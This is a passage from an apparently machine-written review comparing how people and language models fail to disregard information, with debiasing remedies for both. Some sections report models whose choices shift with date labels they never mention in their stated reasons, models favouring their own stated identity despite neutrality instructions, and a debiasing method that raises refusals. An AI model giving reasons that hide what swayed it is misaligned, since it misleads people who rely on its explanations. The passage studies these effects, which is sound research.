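To test whether fairness training causes the tilt towards women, the researchers would need two more copies of the model. They would train both to follow instructions, using only tasks unrelated to fairness or social groups, and then give the second a developer's usual fairness training. If that training causes the tilt, only the second copy should favour women before being told to ignore gender. Both copies should then receive the instructions "Do not favour men" and "Do not favour women". A tilt caused by training would benefit the same group under both instructions, whereas a model responding to hints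 in the wording would favour a different group under each.

An easier test needs no fine-tuning. Christian and Mazor's blinded prompts left out the instruction as well as race and gender. Adding the instruction back would show how much of the shift happens when the model has nothing to correct. If the shift were as large as before, a wrong estimate could not be the main cause. If it were much smaller, all three explanations would remain possible, because a model might need to see that an applicant is a woman before it can act on a hint to favour her.

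## Do the failures in people and models have the same cause?

When asked to disregard information, both people and models may correct for it too little or too much, and sometimes the request backfires. A shared mechanism could explain this similarity, but so could the task itself.

As in the flexible correction model, anyone who corrects a judgement without seeing the blinded answer has to guess the size of the influence. Suppose a fact raises a rating by 1 point, and raters subtract their guesses of its effect, which range from −2 to 4 points with every value equally likely. The guesses are right on average, but two thirds of the raters end up farther from the blinded answer than if they had left the rating alone. If the fact had raised the rating by 4 points and the guesses had missed by the same amounts, no correction would have backfired.

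This arithmetic applies to both people and models, and it implies that backfires will be most common where the original bias is small, as it was for Petty and colleagues' attentive students and in Qwen's scholarship decisions. Christian and Mazor conclude that models, like people, struggle to work out what they would have decided if they hadn't known a fact. That can be true even if people and models make their errors in completely different ways.

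To show that the failures have the same cause, researchers would have to find that the same changes to the task make the error grow or shrink in both people and models. For example, if jurors and models both keep using a recording because it seems true, then learning that it is unreliable should help both disregard it, and learning that the police had no warrant should help less.

### When information changes how people see the rest

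In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into an account of what happened and why, rather than adding it up item by item. According to their story model, jurors fill gaps in the account with their general knowledge, then choose the verdict that fits it best.

In a 1988 experiment, mock jurors heard the same evidence about a fatal stabbing in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict the defendant of murder. When the researchers swapped the two orders, 31% did. Evidence seems to count for more when jurors can easily turn it into a story.

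Suppose jurors hear a recording in which the defendant admits owing the victim money, and the judge then excludes it. The debt suggests a motive, so the defendant's visit to the victim's house that evening starts to look like a confrontation. The judge won't tell the jurors to reconsider the visit, because the evidence for it is admissible. They can sincerely set the recording aside and still convict because of how they now see the visit. Pennington and Hastie's experiment supports only part of this explanation, since it included no excluded evidence. But Fischhoff's students reinterpreted other facts in this way when they learned how a war had ended.

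Research on retracted information comes closer to the jurors' problem. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, people still used the paint and gas to explain it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It can't happen because people think the information is true but forbidden, since they had been told it was false.

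Johnson and Seifert found that an immediate correction worked no better than a late one. This counts against the explanation that people draw conclusions from the paint and gas, then fail to find and undo them all, because an immediate correction leaves less time to draw conclusions. Merely having the paint and gas in mind didn't produce the effect unless they helped to explain the fire, and offering another cause reduced it. People seem to keep a discredited cause partly because without it they can't explain what happened.

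Later meta-analyses also found that some influence remains, but their estimates of its size differ. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) estimated it at about 0.1 standard deviations and, unlike Johnson and Seifert, found that late corrections worked less well. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) estimated it at 0.75 or more, and found that the influence was stronger when people had thought of reasons to support the false claim. We would expect that last result if the claim had already changed how people saw other things.

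### Corrected statements in language models

No published experiment appears to repeat the warehouse study with language models, but several have tested simpler corrections. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine open models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then measured how strongly each model favoured Thursday when completing a sentence about the meeting's date. In a comparison prompt, Thursday was the date of a dinner, so the mere mention of Thursday could not explain any difference between the prompts.

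In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement raised the log-odds of the old value by 0.6 to 2.3, multiplying the odds by roughly 2 to 10. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the odds. These figures don't show how often a model would give the wrong day.

Ding also blocked attention between different parts of the text to trace how the old value reached the answer. In six models, blocking attention from the answer to the original statement made little difference, but blocking it from all the later text removed the effect. In these models, the old value reached the answer through the later text, including the correction itself. In the other three, much or all of the old value came directly from the original statement.

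The results from the six models are the best evidence that information can still affect how a model processes later text after it has been corrected. But the paint and gas influenced people only when they helped to explain the fire, and a meeting's date doesn't explain anything. This suggests that the two effects have different causes, although nobody has tested people on Ding's sentences or models on Johnson and Seifert's messages.

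An old value can keep influencing a model through a longer conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models in conversations where users searched for things such as restaurants and sometimes changed their requirements. Hiding a value lowered the log-odds in its favour by 14.66 on average when it was still current, and by 6.31 when the user had already replaced it. Hiding the only mention of a value would make it less likely anyway, so the change in influence over time is better evidence. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended on both about equally, and the other four depended more on the old one.

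This is partly because these models calculate their internal representation of each word only from that word and the ones before it, so a later correction cannot change that representation. Ding shows this with the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first assume that the man hunted the deer, then discover that "the deer" is the subject of "ran". The first reading makes models more likely to interpret the next sentence in the same way. When Ding replaced the internal representation of "the deer" with one from a version where a comma prevents the misreading, only 37% of this effect remained on average. Replacing the representations of the words after it removed none of the effect.

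People also show traces of the first reading. Participants in a 2006 experiment that Ding cites gave the verb an object in 33.6% of the sentences they completed after reading a misleading sentence, compared with 29.1% after reading a version with a comma. But nothing suggests that the human brain keeps a copy of each word that later words cannot change.

False facts from training can do a different kind of damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small model on false capital cities, then retrained it on the true ones. The retrained model ranked the right capital higher in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in a game that used its yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities, it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that had the same retraining but was never trained on the false facts was right 88.4% of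 the time.

The false training had damaged the retrained model's ability to use what it knew, but its answers led to the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. This differs from continued influence, which Johnson and Seifert observed when readers went on using the specific claim that the messages had retracted.

### Comparing the possible causes

The other candidate causes have uneven support in models. One is that the size of the bias is unknown. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised three models' average accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on questions about the illusion of control (the belief that one can influence chance events), but lowered it by 21.0 points on questions about whether to take a smaller reward sooner. However, the paper suggests that the instructions disrupted useful rules of thumb, so the losses may be unrelated to misjudging the size of a bias.

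Models also respond to how credible information seems. According to *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), false statements such as "Water itself is highly toxic" lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT and two other early models more when the source was more credible. The statements also led to errors on loosely related questions. But the researchers didn't ask the models to disregard the statements, so the result doesn't show that models keep using information they treat as true after being told to disregard it.

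Some evidence suggests that models have no counterpart to mental load. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models a formatting rule to follow while they solved a maths problem. The models almost always followed rules against using commas or certain words, but compliance with some rules about how to end or format the answer fell by as much as 50 points. Wegner's theory instead predicts lower compliance with the rules against using words. However, the test used only six prompts for each type of rule, and a maths problem may not strain a model the way a second task strains a person.

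The table sets out the evidence for each candidate, with a test that researchers could run on both people and models:

| Possible cause | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | Test for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the thing | White-bear experiments, though most lack a group that never heard of the bear | Rana found that a few bans turned an unlikely word into the first choice | Compare a ban, a mention without a ban, and no mention |
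| The information has changed how everything else is read | Continued influence, and Fischhoff's ratings of relevance | Ding found that corrected values still had influence in eight of nine models | Give the information before or after the other evidence |
| The size of the bias is unknown | Petty and colleagues' students corrected for a bias they did not have | Christian and Mazor found overcorrection, which also has other explanations | Tell half the participants the size of the bias |
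| The information seems true and useful | Kassin and Sommers's jurors ignored an inaudible recording but not one made without a warrant | **No counterpart shown** for disregard instructions | Exclude the same evidence as unreliable or as illegally obtained |
| Attention is loaded | Load made suppressed thoughts more frequent in a few experiments | **No counterpart shown** | Add a second task without making the text longer |
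| The prohibition provokes resistance | Wolf and Montgomery's jurors used evidence more after a firmer order | **No counterpart shown** | Change only how firm the order is |

A positive result in one of these tests could still have different causes in people and models. For example, if a firmer order made a model use the evidence more, the model might be treating the emphasis as a sign that the evidence matters. Reactance requires something like resentment, and the model's answer alone can't show whether it was present.

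### Influences that nobody mentions

People often don't know what has influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

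Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they offer reasons that seem plausible. If so, the eleven jurors in Shoemaker's trial who swore they could disregard the prosecutor's question may have been sincere but mistaken.

Models can also fail to mention what changed their answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They labelled one text as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points for factual explanations, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points for creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons for these choices.

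A model that leaves the date out of its reason may still have access to the date's influence on its choice. Nisbett and Wilson followed up with a direct question, but Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a concise reason. They also didn't tell the models to ignore the labels. Mentioning the date didn't stop it from influencing the models. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of its reasons for choosing between factual explanations, but the date still changed its choices by 32 points.

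Models may leave the date out of their explanations for a different reason than people do. They learn to write explanations from human text, in which people praise a story for its style and rarely admit that a date swayed them. A model could reproduce that habit even if its internal activity clearly represented the date.

### Differences in memory, motive and training

Some of the strongest evidence against a common mechanism comes from memory tests. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values, such as "landform: moraine" followed by "landform: valley" and "landform: dune", then asked for the latest value in each of 46 categories. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell steadily, approaching zero for many models. At first, most errors were older values from the same category.

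People's accuracy on this task levels off instead. Wang and Sun suggest that people, unlike models, can detach an outdated value from its category. Telling the models to forget earlier values helped only slightly, while similar instructions helped people in an earlier experiment that Wang and Sun cite. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones did better, so the gap may be smaller now.

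*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found another difference between people and models. In all 39 models tested, older information interfered with memory of newer information more than the reverse. According to the paper, people who learn pairs of items typically show the opposite pattern. This difference matters for disregard instructions because the forbidden information usually comes first and the correction later.

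People and models also make different mistakes. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models repeated strings of digits. In one condition, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. Models often got one or two digits wrong in the middle of an otherwise perfect sequence, which people rarely do. People and models can therefore get similar overall scores while forgetting in different ways.

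Motives are harder to compare. Jurors may want a just verdict or resent the judge, and these motives exist before the instruction. Models can show something that looks like self-interest. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), versions of GPT and Gemini favoured whichever model they were identified as in the prompt, even when they were also told to be neutral. The preference followed the stated identity whether or not it was true, so unlike most human self-interest, it could be redirected to a rival with one sentence.

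People and models can also differ in what sways them. *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* (Mousicos, 2025) describes University of Chicago research in which emotional and other non-legal factors significantly influenced human judges but not GPT-4o. If a model already ignores sympathy without being told to, its success at ignoring sympathy when instructed wouldn't show that it is better than people at disregarding information.

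Even close similarities between people and models are hard to interpret because models learn from human writing, including courtroom dramas and psychology textbooks. A model might imitate a juror who can't forget a confession without sharing the cause of real jurors' failures. Fairness training, which may explain some of the models' overcorrection, also has no close equivalent in jurors.

### The same case for people and models

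No published experiment appears to have given people and models the same evidence and the same instruction to disregard it, along with a blinded baseline for each. Experiments with simulated jurors come close but leave out the instruction.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked roughly 1,200 American adults to imagine two men, George and William, on trial for robbery. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much George's confession would increase their chance of finding William guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then predicted each participant's rating from their sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

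GPT-4.1 was wrong by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. People's own ratings differed from their group's mean by an average of 2.03 points, so always guessing that mean would have been more accurate than any of the three models. Claude's ratings were also too low by an average of 2.34 points. Models can therefore differ from people before anyone gives an instruction to disregard information, so comparing only their final judgements would be misleading.

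Other work finds resemblances between people and models. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated a human mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models showed similar biases to people, but were more consistent and more reluctant to convict, according to NYU Shanghai's summary of the research, *Large Language Models as Jurors*.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented cases. Adding a statement from the defendant left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. Wu compares this to research in which a similar percentage of human jurors kept their first impression of a case. But the models judged each case separately with and without the statement, so they had no first impression to keep.

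A direct comparison could use a new trial summary, because models may have read about the published experiments. Researchers would randomly assign people to the versions below and give each version to several models in fresh conversations:

| Version | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| No recording and no instruction | The blinded baseline, *b* |
| Recording without comment | The uninstructed judgement, *d* |
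| Recording excluded as unreliable | *i* when the evidence seems worthless |
| Recording excluded as illegally obtained | *i* when the evidence still seems true |
| Instruction about a recording that nobody has heard | The effect of the instruction alone |

In each group that receives the recording, half would get it before the other evidence and half after. Every person and model would estimate the probability of guilt and then rate each piece of the other evidence. If the recording works by changing how they see the other evidence, it should have more influence when it comes first, and their ratings of that evidence should shift too.

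The models should judge the case themselves, because if researchers ask them to play jurors, the answers may only reflect predictions of what jurors would do. The comparison would also need many different models, since running one model a thousand times isn't the same as testing a thousand people.

Even an exact copy of a human experiment can give misleading results when used on models. When Ding scored models the same way as the 2006 experiment on misread sentences, seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite of the human result. These models had often written misleading sentences of their own, without a comma, and the scoring counted those sentences as evidence against any lasting effect. When Ding excluded them, all twelve models tested showed an effect in the same direction as people.

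## Can a better instruction help?

A disregard instruction tells people what to ignore but not how to ignore it. Several researchers have left the information in place and changed the instruction, usually by adding a reason to distrust the information or a task to do before answering.

### Four aids for jurors

Sandberg and colleagues wrote a summary of a murder trial in which the defendant had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Jurors also learned of the defendant's old conviction, which the judge told them to disregard. The researchers added up to four aids to this instruction:

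- **Suspicion.** In closing, the defence lawyer asked why the prosecution had brought up an inadmissible conviction, and suggested that its case must be weak.
- **A reason.** The judge explained that the rules treat old convictions as less relevant than recent ones.
- **Commitment.** Jurors agreed at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- **Advice.** Jurors suggested how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

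The first two aids had worked in earlier experiments. In two 1997 experiments by Steven Fein and colleagues, jurors who received incriminating information but heard the defence cast doubt on the motives behind it convicted about as often as jurors who never received it. Kassin and Sommers's jurors ignored a recording once the judge called it inaudible. The other two aids came from research on persuasion, which has found, for example, that people who have agreed to buy a car at a bargain price still tend to buy it when the price rises.

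In the first experiment, 322 American adults eligible for jury service read the case in 16 versions, one for each combination of aids. No single aid, pair or set of three had a reliable effect. The interaction of all four was significant (*p* = 0.03), and Sandberg and colleagues report that not-guilty votes rose from 48% with no aids to 60% with all four.

The 48% seems to be a misreading. In this type of analysis, the four-way interaction compares jurors who received none, two or four of the aids with jurors who received one or three, so it can't show that four aids work better than none. The published coefficients imply that 48% was the average across all 16 versions, and that about 54% of jurors with no aids voted not guilty. With about 20 jurors per version, the difference between 54% and 60% is roughly one juror. The researchers also ran 15 tests without correcting for their number,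 which gives a better than even chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

The second experiment gave a new group of 624 people one of four versions:

| What jurors heard | Jurors | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the old conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| The conviction and the judge's instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four aids | 156 | 37.2% |

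Jurors who heard about the old conviction and received the package voted guilty 6.3 percentage points less often than jurors who never heard about it. Read literally, this makes *r*, the share of the influence that remains, about −5, which is both an overcorrection and a backfire. But the old conviction had raised guilty votes by only 1.2 points, so there was almost nothing to correct and the ratio means little. The 6.3-point gap could also be chance. Sandberg and colleagues did not test it, and with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points lower to 4 points higher.

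Even the package's advantage over the ordinary instruction is uncertain. It was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone (*p* = 0.049, compared with 0.098 in a two-tailed test).

If the package does lower convictions, it may do so without making jurors disregard anything. The defence lawyer's speech gives them an argument that the prosecution's case is weak, which the jurors who never heard of the prior conviction did not hear. A judge could not make that argument, because judges have to appear impartial. The other three aids would take only a short explanation and a few minutes of the jury's time, but neither experiment shows that they work without the speech.

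### Telling a model what is wrong with the information

Models provide better evidence that a reason for distrust can help. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check answers that cited internet technical standards. An answer was wrong if a newer standard had replaced the one it cited. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and could usually infer from these that one had replaced the other.

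The researchers then added a line from an official-looking record. They had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". In another version, they added a true warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each model caught:

| Model | No record | Record | Record and warning | *r* |
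|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0.62 |

The models in the first column never saw the record, so their results are a blinded baseline. The warning brought three of the four models back to that baseline or very close to it, although Claude had lost only eight catches and its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

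The warning also brought back mistakes the models had made when they couldn't see the record. Some answers cited a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and the record correctly listed these standards as "in force". GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these 48 answers without the record, to none with it, and to 8 again after the warning. A successful disregard instruction should have exactly this effect, but someone who wants the fewest errors overall would have to weigh the additional errors the warning helps models catch against the false objections it brings back.

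Making the record more accurate did not have the same effect. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. The models seem to have needed a reason to doubt the record, not just more accurate wording. When the researchers called the line an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini caught 18 errors, GPT-5.5 all 24, Claude 17 and Gemma only 2.

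By contrast, Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores without saying what was wrong with them, and this removed only about half of the scores' effect on a summary's grade. Shah and colleagues point out that their own warning named a specific defect and that their models had access to the evidence against the record. Either could explain the difference. Their models resemble the jurors who disregarded the inaudible recording, but the experiment did not test a reason for exclusion that left the record believable, so it does not show whether models can disregard believable information.

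### Considering the opposite

Information can influence people even when they know it is worthless. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 guessed 45% on average, and those who saw 10 guessed 25%. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that warning people about the influence of such a number, and even telling them in which direction it would shift their estimates, did not reduce its effect.

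An alternative is to have people think of reasons why their view could be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, it reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on 60 mechanics and car dealers. An experimenter showed them a ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth, mentioning that he had thought of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Half of them had to argue against the experimenter's figure before estimating the car's value, and this reduced the figure's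 influence on their estimates.

Mussweiler and colleagues attribute anchoring to what comes to mind. Someone who considers whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of a Mercedes and still have expensive cars in mind when estimating the price. Arguing against the figure brings cheaper cars to mind as well. But a mechanic might also hesitate to contradict a potential customer, and asking for objections would remove that awkwardness without changing what the mechanic believed.

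The experiment had no group that valued the car without hearing a figure. A smaller difference between the high and low groups therefore shows that the figure mattered less, but not that either group's estimates moved closer to what people would have given without hearing one. The same is true of any study that compares only high anchors with low ones.

When people consider the opposite, they don't have to estimate how large their bias is, as they would if they tried to correct for it. They add contrary thoughts instead of subtracting an influence. But those thoughts may carry too much or too little weight, and asking for more of them can make the judgment worse.

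Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten showed more. Ten were hard to think of, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways the event could have gone. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same effect when people listed twelve thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election. The effect disappeared when they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

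The method takes little time, but the number of reasons to ask for depends on how easily people think of them, so a judge would have to guess how many would help a particular jury.

### Asking a model to find its own bias

One remedy for models resembles considering the opposite, because it makes the model look for what is wrong with an answer before choosing it. Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, using 15,556 questions that did not contain enough information for an answer. In one question, a tutor has a Black student and a white student, one of whom is aiming for an A while the other just wants to pass. The model has to say which student is aiming for the A, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

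In the first method, the model explained which of the possible answers relied on invalid assumptions, then answered. In the second, it answered, and the researchers told it to remove bias from its answer by answering again. A bias score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means that every answer follows it:

| Method | Bias score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.136 | 69.8% |
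| Explain first | 0.045 | 83.8% |
| Answer again | 0.023 | 82.1% |

Neither student's race settles the question, so a blinded model should also answer "can't be determined". Both methods therefore moved the answers towards the baseline. However, a model that gave this answer to every question would get a perfect score, because Gallegos and colleagues left out questions whose text contains the answer. Fairness prompts misled Yang and colleagues' models on questions of that kind. Gallegos and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from more caution.

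Answering again corrected 19.5% of the responses and turned 4.5% from right to wrong. Refusals and other unusable replies also became more common, rising from 0.3% to 5.1% on questions about gender identity. Both methods require an extra exchange with the model for every question, which adds cost and delay.

The benefit did not carry over to another task. *Bias after Prompting* gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun meant. For each occupation, the researchers measured the size of the gap between how often a model chose it for "he" and for "she", then averaged the results. For Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 27.8 percentage points with a plain question, 29.0 when the model explained first, and 29.6 when it answered again.

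### Contradicting a stereotype instead of forbidding it

Wegner's students had less trouble with the white bear after they had practised thinking of a red Volkswagen instead. *Bias after Prompting* reports a loosely similar remedy for models, in which the prompt supplies a competing idea without forbidding anything. For a question about a flutist and a drummer, the prompt might begin by stating that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. A milder version used "most" instead of "all".

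| Statement given to Llama 3 8B | Average gap between "he" and "she" | Correct answers when the sentence settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 points | 94.9% |
| Neutral, such as "all people are alive" | 28.9 points | 95.3% |
| "All" contradicts the stereotype | 18.1 points | 87.9% |
| "Most" contradicts the stereotype | 9.3 points | 96.0% |

Both versions moved the average gap towards zero, the baseline for a blinded model. The neutral statements did not, so the effect depended on the content and not just on adding a sentence.

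But much of the remaining bias ran the other way. Without the statements, the gaps for individual occupations correlated at 0.98 with the biases Llama showed when simply completing a text. With the statements, the correlation was −0.62 for "all" and −0.47 for "most". Occupations that the model had associated with men now tended to go to women, and vice versa. The model overcorrected, although the statements did not backfire on average.

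Under the flexible correction model, we would expect this from any counterweight of fixed size. The same "all" statements also reversed the pattern in Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, where the correlations were −0.80 and −0.56. The old pattern persisted in Falcon 40B, where the correlation stayed at 0.87. Whoever writes the statements has to know which way the model is biased and how strongly it will react, and has to put false claims in the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the false "all" claims also cut accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype from 98.4% to 80.5%.

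### Extra steps before answering

Researchers have also tried general requests to think harder. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested several such requests on two small models from 2024, using two kinds of anchor. In 60 questions, they first asked the model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a suggested figure. In another 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight.

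The table gives the percentage of questions on which the number had a clear effect:

| Addition to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, suggested figure | Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5-7B, suggested figure | Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
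| Improve your answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Set a standard, then answer | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

For the irrelevant numbers, the researchers also asked the questions with no number, which gave a blinded baseline. Measured against it, every addition to the prompt made anchoring more common in both models. Some of the increases are tiny, since one question is worth about 2.5 points, but none of these prompts showed any sign of restoring the blinded answers. The suggested figures had no such baseline. Having the model set a standard for its answer first looks like the best remedy in those columns, but they only compare high anchors with low ones, as in the experiment with the Opel.

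A more specific request did slightly better. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models business decisions with and without an anchor, and in a third version told them to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchor moved the answers by an average of 16.3% of the answer scale. Restating the numbers reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, so *r* is about 0.91.

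The reduction appeared in all five anchoring questions and in five of the seven models, but with so few questions it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). The instruction adds only one line to the prompt and a few words to the answer. The result is also slight evidence against the idea that naming a thing always strengthens its influence, since the model repeats the anchor just before it decides. Kraishan tested only models, but it would be easy to ask people to do the same.

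Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or any of the five other biases that Kraishan tested. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in two reasoning models, but they compared different models, while Kraishan varied the reasoning limit within each one. Changing the limit had little effect on how much some models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whenever reasoning was switched on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, so the experiment provides little evidence about current models that reason at much greater length.

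### Reminding a model of its date

Models seem to benefit more from restating the task than from restating the information they should ignore. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended on a certain date, and added one or two short steps before the answer. In self-recall, the model stated its own cutoff date. In question-recall, it wrote a sentence of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years.

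They used the questions of Gao, Zhang and colleagues, including the difficult ones about consequences, such as the date of the Tokyo Olympics. The table gives the percentage of these that each model answered correctly for its imaginary date:

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With self-recall | With both recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
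| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads a model to retrieve facts from after the cutoff, while the recall steps keep it focused on facts it is allowed to use. In question-recall, the model writes out a rough equivalent of the board that helped the Battleship players in Mazor and colleagues' study.

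Asai and colleagues also counted how often a model abandoned its present-day answer for any other. With self-recall, this rose from 56.7% to 77.2% for GPT-4o, an increase of 20.5 points, but correct answers rose by only 14.1 points. In the remaining cases, the model dropped its present-day answer but didn't give the one it would have given without the later knowledge. Even the correct answers are only an indirect baseline, since a model that really lacked that knowledge might have got some of them wrong.

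A second test shows a larger gain but is easier to pass by accident. The researchers asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The two recalls together raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model more likely to say "no" would have scored as well. Adding events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is "yes", would show whether the model was applying the cutoff or just saying "no" more often.

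## Does keeping the information out work better?

With every instruction in the last section, the person or model had to undo the influence of information they had already received. If they never receive it, there is no influence to undo, and their judgement is the blinded baseline. But somebody still has to decide what to withhold, clues to the withheld information may remain, and the blinded judgement may be worse than the informed one.

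### Courts and laboratories

American lawyers can ask for a ruling on evidence before the jury hears it, through a motion *in limine*. The judge examines the disputed evidence without the jury and can forbid lawyers and witnesses to mention it. In Brenda Shoemaker's trial, such an order might have prevented the prosecutor's half-question about an earlier incident. This only works for evidence that somebody anticipates. It also doesn't help when a judge decides the case alone, unless a second judge makes the ruling.

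Some evidence is improper for one question but necessary for another. A criminal record may matter for the sentence but not the verdict, and the cost of an injury matters for damages but not for who caused the crash. A court can split the trial so that jurors settle the first question before they hear evidence about the second. American death penalty cases have one stage for guilt and another for the sentence. Splitting a trial can take more time, and jurors may still guess at what they haven't heard, as the Arizona juries did about insurance.

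Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they know that a suspect has confessed. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years earlier. The researchers falsely told them it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. Only five examiners took part, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any misleading story.

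Sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information:

1. The examiner analyses the print or DNA from the crime scene and records its features.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
3. Other details that the analysis needs come last. Irrelevant ones, such as a confession, never reach the examiner.

If the examiner later revises the first analysis, the change stays on record. Unlike a court, the laboratory therefore has a blinded judgement from the same person in the same case.

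### Auditions behind a screen

Starting in the 1970s, many major American orchestras put a screen between candidates and the audition committee, usually in the early rounds. Goldin and Rouse's *Orchestrating Impartiality* (1997) reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of passing certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning the final severalfold. The study became famous after its publication in 2000, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cited it in a dissent, according to Reason's *Junk science*.

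The published version covers 7,065 candidates at eight orchestras. Among all of them, women did slightly worse relative to men behind a screen than in full view. Goldin and Rouse suspected that blind auditions had attracted more women who were less qualified, so they compared the results of musicians who had auditioned both ways:

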